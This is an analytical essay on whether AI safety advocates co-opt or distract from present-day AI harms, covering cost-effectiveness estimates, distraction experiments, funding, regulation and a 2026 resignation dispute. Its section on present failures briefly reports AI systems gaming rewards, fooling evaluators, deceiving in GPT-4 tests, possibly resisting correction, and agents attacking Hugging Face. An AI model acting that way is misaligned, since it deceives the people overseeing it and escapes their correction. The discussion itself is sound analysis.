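The first project would replace a program that hospitals use to decide which emergency patients to admit. The program underestimates how ill some patients are, and some of those patients are sent home and die. Replacing it would save 1,000 lives.

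The second project is research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and the research would reduce that to 0.999%. That lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 100,000, so with eight billion people alive, the research saves 80,000 lives on average. There is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that it makes no difference, and a one in 100,000 chance that it saves everyone. Still, a foundation that counts lives this way will value the research 80 times as much as the first project. This calculation doesn't rely on longtermism, because it counts only people alive today.

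| Project and invented assumptions | Lives saved by $100 million, on average |
|---|---|
| Replace the hospital program | 1,000 |
| AI research: 1% risk, removes a thousandth of it | 80,000 |
| AI research: 0.1% risk, removes a thousandth of it | 8,000 |
| AI research: 1% risk, removes a ten-thousandth of it | 8,000 |
| AI research: 0.1% risk, removes a ten-thousandth of it | 800 |

The research still has the higher expected benefit if either the risk or the effect of the spending is a tenth of what was assumed, but not if both are. The two communities often disagree by much more than that. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would expect the research to save eight lives, and would think the foundation had abandoned 1,000 patients for very little.

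The example favors present-day harms in one respect, because most of the harms that ethics researchers study don't kill people. A count of deaths leaves out wrongful arrests and rejected job applications, as well as who suffers. Somebody who gives extra weight to the people who are already worst off might replace the hospital program first, though on the first set of assumptions the extra weight would have to be more than eightyfold.

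### Estimates that count only people alive today

Eli Lifland made a real comparison of this kind in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He started from a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and an old estimate that another $100 million a year would remove a hundredth of that risk, and he guessed that the spending would have to last 30 years. That comes to $3 billion for eight million lives, or $375 a life, compared with $4,500 a life for charities that hand out malaria nets.

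Lifland considered the estimates so shaky that he treated differences of up to a hundredfold as rough equality, and concluded that without counting future people, the case for putting existential risk first was "not a slam dunk". A commenter expected further donations to do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion dollars. Applied to Lifland's figure for AI, that would raise the cost of saving a life to between $3,750 and $37,500, so bed nets would do about as well or much better. Lifland replied that it was unclear whether past efforts, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

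Governments have more room to spend than donors. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much of its income a country should give up to lower the risk. His main calculation places no value on future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

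Jones's starting assumptions are a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that a full year's GDP would buy half of that possible reduction. On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He offers a simple approximate test of whether to spend anything at all:

effectiveness × years × value of the lives that spending could save (in years of GDP) > 1

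Jones's assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The result falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if spending is one-fifth as effective. In both cases the country should spend nothing. He then ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in about a third of the runs.

Ranking extinction risk above present-day harms can follow from concern for people alive today, as long as the risk isn't tiny and money can reduce it. But Jones takes the money from ordinary consumption, so his result supports spending far more on preventing extinction without taking any money from work on bias. The premise that people have to choose between harms fits a foundation with a fixed budget better than a government, which could tax people a little more and pay for both.

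Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should spend much more, but questions whether people see the loss of everyone as the sum of individual deaths, as Jones has to assume. She calculated that US spending on asteroid deflection implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's model would suggest. The public may not think of extinction as economists do, or may find it hard to judge small probabilities. Either way, advocates can't assume that people who share their worry about AI also accept the calculation behind their ranking.

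### Concern, priority and impression

The critics' best answer is to accept the whole ranking. The ranking explains why the foundation pays for research instead of replacing the hospital program, but not why its brochure opens with a photograph of a patient whom the program sent home. If the research is 80 times more valuable, the brochure could describe only the research, but it includes the patient because readers respond to patients.

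The defense conflates concern, priority and impression. An advocate is concerned about a harm if they want it reduced and would give something up to reduce it. Priority is how much money and effort they devote to that harm compared with others. Impression is what a reasonable listener concludes about their concern and priority.

The foundation's director may be sincerely upset about the patients and still give the hospital project nothing, because her priorities follow from her estimates. But a donor who reads the brochure may think that part of her $100 will go toward replacing the program. Every sentence in the brochure can be true, and the director's sincerity doesn't prevent the misunderstanding. A cynic who felt nothing for the patients but said plainly that his group didn't work on hospital software would mislead nobody.

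Sincere concern about present-day harms clears safety advocates of hypocrisy, but they can co-opt those harms without being hypocrites. They have a better reply to the charge of co-option when they mention the harms only briefly, because someone who mentions misinformation in passing promises no more than a cancer researcher who mentions malaria.

### What an advocate would have to disclose

The foundation could fix its brochure with two sentences next to the photograph: "This patient's story shows how poorly hospitals test the software they buy. Your donation will pay for research on future AI and won't replace this program." The disclosure has to reach the people who see the appeal and tell them what the money or law they are supporting would do for the victim. A ranking of priorities published elsewhere on the website wouldn't be enough. The added sentences might reduce donations, and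 the size of the drop would show how much the foundation had gained from a mistaken impression.

Policy writers find it easier than fundraisers do to be open about their priorities. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on severe risks to public safety, acknowledges the risks of present-day models and the calls for oversight on a range of issues, then states, "We focus on one such issue". A reader knows from the summary what the proposals are for.

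Some safety advocates ask for similar candor about their own reasons. In a comment under his post, Lifland wrote that recruiting people by talking only about short-term deaths felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent", since those deaths might not justify the ranking. He thought it would help to admit that people care about extinction in large part because it seems worse than many billions of deaths.

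A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit can reveal whether concern for future people affects someone's priorities. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that if only the present generation counts, the difference between peace and the 99% catastrophe is far larger than the difference between the two catastrophes. An advocate who says she prioritizes extinction for the sake of people alive today should therefore worry almost as much about the 99% catastrophe. If she thinks extinction is much worse, she is probably also thinking of future generations, and her audience might want to know that.

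In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to leave their strongest reason, the interests of future generations, out of their case for government spending to prevent catastrophes. They think voters would reject the sacrifices that a policy based on those interests could require, so they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans, and that Americans alive today would get about 80% of that.

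Shulman and Thornley set out their strategy in public, and they want longtermists to commit to not pressing governments to impose larger sacrifices than the cost-benefit analysis supports. Both facts count against reading the strategy as saying whatever works. An advocate who mentions bias could make a comparable commitment. If biased software is one of her reasons for regulating AI, she should support the regulations that would reduce bias and object when legislators drop them.

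Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics also want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, and so partly enables the harm those companies do, whether or not the risk is real. This is harder for safety advocates to concede, because they dispute that such talk has this effect. They could grant that companies may benefit without accepting that their warnings enable the harm.

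### Shared causes

Another defense of using present-day harms in the appeal is that bias and extinction have the same causes, so anyone who works on the causes works on both. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities want to address competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. Safety advocates could add that AI systems are opaque. A patient whom the hospital program sends home can't find out why, and a safety tester can't be sure whether a model is hiding something.

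Weak liability is the best example for this defense. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms spread across society. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. A rule against liability disclaimers would help with both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. The AI Now Institute proposed such a rule, and the Center for AI Safety endorsed it, because a developer could otherwise use a standard legal notice to pass all responsibility to customers who can't fix the system. Under the rule, the hospital's supplier would have to answer for its program, and a company with a dangerous model would have to be more careful.

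But the law is weaker against some harms than others. According to an article in Lawfare, developers who act negligently can already be liable for physical harm and property damage. The families of the dead patients might have a case today, while someone rejected by hiring software has suffered neither kind of damage and has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so liability can help prevent one only by making companies careful about smaller accidents. The Future of Life Institute, in recommendations on the US Senate's plans for AI, asked for strict liability for development that amounts to an "abnormally dangerous activity". If legislators applied that rule only to the most powerful models, it would help prevent catastrophes but do nothing about hiring software.

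Concentrated power is a weaker shared cause, because the two communities may want opposite remedies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) notes that decentralizing the AI industry may make enforcement harder. A regulator who fears catastrophe can watch five large companies more easily than five thousand small ones. Ethics researchers who object to the power of large companies might still prefer many small ones. They also worry that expensive safety rules would protect large companies from competitors. For example, a license that only the largest developers can afford might lower the risk of extinction but strengthen the companies that ethics researchers blame for present-day harms.

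### Shared remedies

The other defense is that the same laws would help with both problems, whatever their causes. The Center for AI Safety makes this argument for many proposals, including human oversight of automated systems. An official who can overrule a biased decision could also detect and switch off a hazardous system.

Audits and disclosure can work the same way, depending on the details. A bias audit compares a program's error rates for different groups of people, while an audit for catastrophic risk checks whether a model can deceive its testers or help someone make a weapon. A law serves both concerns if it requires outside audits of any system that affects people's rights or safety and names both kinds of test. If it leaves the choice of tests to a regulator with only weapons experts on staff, the hospital program may never be tested for bias. Protection for whistleblowers, which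 the Future of Life Institute also wants, would cover reports of "unsafe practices", and an engineer who finds that a program fails Black patients would need to know whether that counts.

Rules on training data are more doubtful as a shared remedy. The Center for AI Safety thinks they might both reduce bias and keep systems from learning the wrong goals. Swoboda and colleagues point out that on some views of existential risk, cleaning bias and toxic material out of the data would do nothing to prevent it. Advocates who hold such a view can still support clean data for the sake of the people it helps, but they can't claim that it serves both concerns.

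A threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, clearly serves only people worried about catastrophic risk. A law might apply only to models above a very high threshold, since developers expect the most dangerous abilities to appear there first. A program that sorts patients or matches faces needs a tiny fraction of that compute, so the law would not cover it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk and the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues recount his argument that smaller, specialized models could prove equally or more disruptive.

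Legislators can write broader thresholds. The Future of Life Institute asked for several, "inclusive of, but not limited to, training compute", any one of which would be enough to bring a system under scrutiny. One could be the number of people whose medical care or benefits a system decides, which would cover the hospital program. Laws can also neglect future risks, and Kolt faulted proposals such as the EU AI Act for dealing mainly with immediate ones. The defense therefore has to be made separately for each law. An advocate who tells a patient's story while asking for audits that cover hospital software is offering that patient something, but one who asks for a compute threshold instead needs another justification.

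### Present failures as evidence

The justification could be that the story is evidence. Nobody can observe a future catastrophe, so people who want to predict one have to study what AI does now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers use prediction, modeling, simulations and historical cases as well as observed harms.

Shulman and Thornley argue this way from failures in which a system did what its training rewarded and not what its designers wanted. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A robot hand used a camera trick to make evaluators believe it was completing its task. Another system, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, kept heading right after its designers moved the coin. They infer that a much more capable system could also learn a goal nobody intended and then resist correction. Häggström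 adds incidents in which GPT-4 showed some skill at deception, in one test involving a CAPTCHA and another involving insider trading. He calls them isolated and relatively harmless, but worries about what larger models could do.

Cases like the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing are the right kind of evidence for a warning about loss of control, but they make poor publicity because they have no sympathetic victims. The cases that do have such victims are weaker evidence. A face-recognition program that confuses two dark-skinned men is doing the task its developers set badly, not showing signs of a goal of its own. Its error suggests that companies sell systems without looking for serious faults, and that the police trust them anyway. This matters for catastrophic risk too, because the builders of more dangerous systems may be just as careless. An advocate can fairly use a wrongful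 arrest as evidence of carelessness, but not as evidence that machines will turn on people.

Critics may still object that this treats victims as data points, because advocates use the arrested man's case as an early warning for everyone else and lose interest in him once they have made their point. Safety advocates can reply that learning from victims is normal and often respectful. Investigators study plane crashes, and bereaved families usually want them to.

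But crash investigators also try to get the fault repaired in planes that are still flying. Families would object if the findings went only to the designers of future aircraft while the old ones stayed in service, whether or not the investigators cared about the dead. It would be reasonable to hold safety advocates to the same standard and expect anyone who cites a wrongful arrest as a warning to support some measure against the next one, even if she works mostly on something else. She could also ask the arrested man whether he minds her citing his case.

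## What people working on present-day harms stand to lose

An AI safety advocate who cites a wrongful arrest and then forgets the arrested man may not have harmed him. He is worse off only if what she said took away something he would otherwise have had, such as a law to prevent similar mistakes. The charge of co-option requires a loss of that kind, either to him or to the people who work on cases like his. They could lose public attention, money, regulation that would have helped them, credit for their work, or a voice in decisions.

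Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing the distraction argument, which is that talk of extinction causes these losses even if the speaker never mentions bias. Evidence against that argument also weakens the charge of co-option, but only partly, because the researchers didn't measure what happens when an advocate uses one harm to argue about another.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and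 Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

The participants then rated AI's harms. In February, Americans rated how capable AI was of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked Americans and Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked a larger American sample all three questions.

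Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If this concern displaced concern about immediate harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is roughly the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

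| What participants rated, for immediate harms | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

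Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reading about extinction may therefore have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which missed the threshold by a thousandth. It may have been chance, since the change in June was slightly positive. But half of the May sample was British, while the June sample was entirely American. Each person in May also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in June rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed, which is more cautious than their title. Hoes summarizes them fairly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring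 at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

The experiments are better evidence about concern than about attention. A person can rate the impact of extinction at 8 out of 10 and still rate the impact of bias at 9, but an editor who fills a newspaper's front page with extinction has to leave other stories out. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to a real choice, but they used only the ratings to test for distraction.

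People also decide what to pay attention to by watching each other. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made this point in Noema in 2023, when they argued that concern about human extinction from AI could draw attention away from problems such as climate change and nuclear war. Someone reading five headlines alone at a computer can't see what other people are paying attention to.

Each group of participants read headlines of only one kind, so no one read an article that began with biased software and ended with extinction. An experiment on co-option would need to give one group that mixed argument and ask whether they came away thinking that a law on very large models would also fix biased hiring software.

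*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which individuals forget about present harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

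Search and social media data are a rougher measure of attention outside the laboratory. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the distraction argument, draw much of their evidence from a post from late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance, wrote for an effective altruist audience and felt closer to the safety community than to the ethics community. The author offered five kinds of evidence (searches, social media followers, grants, policies and a comparison with environmentalism) and called each weak on its own.

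The author compared Google searches from before, during and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Afterward, people searched for Gebru, Bender, three other ethics advocates and organizations such as the AI Now Institute about as often as before, or more often.

General excitement about AI could have increased all the searches at once, so the author also tried to separate its effect from that of interest in existential risk. This meant assuming that nothing else drove both searches about existential risk and searches about the ethics community's topics. On that assumption, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were close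 to zero. The author conceded that the assumption was false, and copyright is also a much broader subject than AI.

Ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker had sudden jumps around that time. Whittaker still complained in June 2023 that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from what regulators needed to solve.

These figures measure attention to people, not to the harms they study. Bender may have gained followers in 2023 because reporters who had interviewed someone about extinction needed an opposing view. A reader who followed her for that reason learned that a linguist thinks the extinction risk is hype, but may have learned nothing about data workers.

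### Investors, executives and politicians

People who make the distraction argument blame talk of existential risk for what investors, executives and politicians do, as well as for what the public thinks. For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present-day harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think this growth is better explained by the success of ChatGPT, which also explains the worry about AI, than by the worry itself. Investors can also pay for work on current problems.

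AI executives are prominent too, but tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries without any talk of extinction, and they usually played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that AI executives owe their influence to wealth and power they already had. They grant that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they consider such lobbying ordinary business behavior.

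Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer public discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people in 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and Google withdrew the feature for more testing. That year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm.

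As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content while vetoing the one about catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they accept that there could be some distraction. Their best point is that critics usually list things that happened alongside the talk of extinction and assume that the talk caused them. But their own case also lacks causal evidence. They say there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment, but nobody seems to have tried very hard to find out. The Gemini example shows how a company reacts when its product embarrasses it in public. This is little evidence of what its lobbyists discuss with legislators, because a company can fix a biased image generator and still prefer that Congress spend its time on superintelligence.

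### Money

Buolamwini said in October 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

The 2023 post is the main attempt to check this against grants. It covers two large American funders of the ethics community, the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, about two thirds more per year. MacArthur also made new grants in 2023, to the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without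 saying how many years it would cover.

The best-known ethics organizations did not lose their main funders in the months after the extinction statement. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it covers only a few organizations and a few months. Foundations can take a long time to approve a grant, and MacArthur may have made its decisions before the extinction debate took off. Ford had been supporting Buolamwini's group since 2019 and was especially unlikely to switch. If concern about extinction diverted money, it probably did so among donors who were new to AI in 2023 and chose a safety group as their first grantee, which no organization's accounts would show as a cut.

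A falling share of total funding isn't by itself a loss for ethics groups. If their budgets double while safety groups' budgets triple, they have a smaller share but more money. They lose funding only if some of the safety money would otherwise have gone to them, and a donor who gives out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness.

Displacement is more plausible inside a company, where teams' salaries come out of the same budget. The most worrying evidence about money is Lazar and Nelson's observation in 2023 that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. But companies could have cut those teams simply to save money, and there were layoffs across the technology industry that year. Independent safety advocates had no say in those decisions, though they may have made the cuts easier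 to defend, if a company could point to its safety researchers when asked about the missing team.

### Regulation

President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more distant dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy technology and transparency. The 2023 post cited the order and the bills as evidence that the government had not been distracted from such subjects.

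The British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable way to plan a summit, since extinction would affect every country and a biased benefits system affects one. But it helps people harmed by biased systems only if those other processes address the bias.

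*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the Lords had in mind included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

People working on bias suffered their clearest losses later. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the British government told its AI institute to stop focusing on bias the following month. Trump did not complain that the order neglected extinction, and revoking it removed its provisions on dangerous models along with those on discrimination, so advocates on both sides lost.

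The 2023 post also considered environmentalism as a precedent, since environmentalists worry about both present pollution and a future catastrophe. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and climate change has dominated international meetings for decades. But rich countries had mostly dealt with dirty air before they took up climate change, and air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over the past thirty years in high- and middle-income countries. The post acknowledged that this share might have fallen faster if governments had cared less about the climate.

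### Credit and a voice in decisions

Ethics researchers complain most about losing their place in AI policymaking, and a survey of public concern can't detect that loss. If a government filled an AI committee with people who study extinction, nobody on it would know how to audit biased hiring software. Yet voters might worry about that software as much as before, in which case Hoes and Gilardi's ratings wouldn't change.

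People working on present-day harms could lose standing as experts, because whoever defines the problem decides whose knowledge counts as expertise. Lazar and Nelson's title, *AI safety on whose terms?*, raises this concern, as does Müller and Spielkamp's demand that people focus on who is accountable for AI. *Big bang, low bar* reports that by late 2023, existential risk from AI had been discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. An essay in Scientific American complained that "AI doomers" were using "junk science" to direct the world's attention. Its example was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data. Outsiders couldn't test this claim because the company wouldn't describe the data. If officials accept such claims, researchers who publish their methods lose influence to people who don't.

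One person's gain in influence is also more likely than a gain in funding to be another's loss. A foundation can raise its budget, but a minister who takes advice from twenty people listens less to each of them. Ethics researchers could receive more invitations after 2023 and still have less effect on what governments did. Somebody could test this by counting witnesses at legislative hearings on AI before and after spring 2023, sorting them by what they had published, and checking whose proposals ended up in bills.

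Some of the people with the most at stake have little voice in either community. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither predictions of catastrophe nor the usual lists of immediate harms capture what AI may do in the Global South, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their results can't show whether the extinction debate has affected Kenyans' concern about present-day harms.

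Loss of credit is harder to establish. The pause letter repeated some proposals the DAIR researchers had made two years earlier and won far more publicity with them. But it also cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and the researchers' objections to the letter made international news. That publicity gave them a chance to claim credit, but they couldn't control what reporters wrote, and most coverage of the letter was about the pause.

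### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

By 2026, the argument about distraction had become an argument about marketing. In May, the BBC examined why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's answer, which was that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labor.

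On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Forlini (2026), the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

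TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that two researchers still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

Critics replied within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and the use of AI in war while executives get rich. Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball reports her complaint and adds that the press believed industry insiders too readily and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Coxon's case partly supports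 this complaint about who gets heard, since Ball calls him a junior researcher and his warning repeated what others had said for years.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a more careful argument. It welcomes the serious talk about regulation that the warnings prompted among lawmakers, including a bipartisan safety bill that had stalled and new action in states and cities. But it objects that a superintelligent machine makes an ideal "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until nobody is responsible. It argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now.

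Gebru developed the point about regulation in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, two days after Trump and a group of technology executives announced voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29. She said the leaders of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She had just won a Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the alternative Nobel, so at least one critic was getting attention that autumn. On November 5 she appeared on a podcast about whether the apocalyptic story was a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Duran (2026), in *The real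 danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, summarizes her view that AI's data centers do devastating environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

Safety advocates answer that the warnings are sincere. Coxon anticipated the accusation, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt," and claiming that executives sound more sensible in public than in private. Alexander argued similarly in October against the idea of a corporate plot. It is hard to see how a resignation that accuses two companies of recklessness could be advertising for them.

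Sincere warnings can still benefit a company, so the critics' argument doesn't depend on a plot. The Contrarian grants that many of the people who issue the warnings are true believers. Forlini complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. When a frightening warning comes without a demand, the people already involved in the decision choose the remedy, and three weeks later those people were Trump and the executives. That sequence is consistent with Gebru's account, although a president who opposed strict rules might have chosen voluntary standards anyway.

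Her claim about liability needs more support. Voluntary standards don't repeal any law, so someone the police wrongly arrest can still sue on the same grounds. The warnings would cause a loss only if Congress would otherwise have passed a binding law, and The Contrarian's account suggests that they made such a law somewhat more likely. TechCentral.ie has better evidence of what executives want. A couple of weeks before Coxon's post, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina, where the US government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach to AI.

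Some critics of the industry took a position between the two sides. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, who thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies plausible. Talking Points Memo had no faith in the probability estimates, but it noticed that left-leaning critics had mostly dismissed the warnings on reflex and thought that response too easy. If officials come to believe that AI agents are dangerous, ethics researchers who dismissed the danger may lose some of their influence because of that dismissal, not because safety advocates took it from them.

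None of the passages that Ball and TechCentral.ie quote from Coxon's post mentions bias, data workers or any other present-day harm. He may have drawn attention away from those harms, but he didn't use them to make his case, so he can't have co-opted them.

### Whether the earlier studies still apply

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read headlines in the first half of 2024, when stories about AI escaping human control mostly described something that might happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack had an identifiable victim, and safety advocates could also cite it as evidence that developers may lose control of more capable systems. The participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, but a repeat of the study might find that the groups had partly merged.

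If they have merged, there could be a kind of distraction that Hoes and Gilardi didn't look for. News about rogue agents might increase concern about immediate harms such as hacking, and concern about biased hiring software might fall further behind. Britain's security institute already made a similar choice when it kept cybercrime and fraud and dropped bias. An average rating for "immediate harms" could rise while concern about bias fell.

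The amount of coverage has changed as well. Survey participants saw five headlines, far less than weeks of news about a post that more than 150 million people may have seen. The basic finding, that worry about one AI risk doesn't automatically reduce worry about another, could easily still hold, because it didn't depend on the warnings being hypothetical. But the effects would probably differ in size.

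Some evidence suggests that concern about present-day harms remained strong in 2026. The Vietnamese news article *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* reports that Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said disputes over data centers, jobs and AI's social effects were building support for stricter regulation. She has an interest in saying so, but as a critic of the industry, she could instead have complained that talk of future risks was a distraction.

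The 2023 evidence on money and regulation has aged worse. The grant figures end before the second Trump administration, and Biden's order, the best example of a government addressing both kinds of risk, has been revoked. Swoboda and colleagues' argument about executives also needs another look. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which gained influence over policy while denying that their product was dangerous. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies, who had said publicly for years that their products might be dangerous, stood beside the president, and the standards they signed were voluntary.

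## Effects on research cooperation

An ethics researcher who thinks safety advocates exploit her subject has a reason to decline when one of them proposes a joint paper. If many researchers feel that way, the perception of co-option deprives both communities of useful work, whether or not the charge is true. It is much easier to count joint papers than to find out why researchers chose not to write one.

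### A map of who writes with whom

The largest count comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). It started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the big machine learning and language processing conferences, FAccT and AIES. Of these, 11,831 matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and removed papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

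Next they labeled each paper by its keywords. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both. They labeled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. For the network of authors, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

A co-authorship study of AI safety and AI ethics research found that 83.1% of links between co-authors joined two people from the same community, so about one in six joined people from different communities. The two communities have similar numbers of links, so about half would have crossed between them if authors had chosen partners without regard to community.

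Roytburg and Miller's other main result concerns chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. They traced the shortest chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers and found that 88.1% ran through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. (The abstract gives the figure as 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim counts authors.) Roytburg and Miller concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of people.

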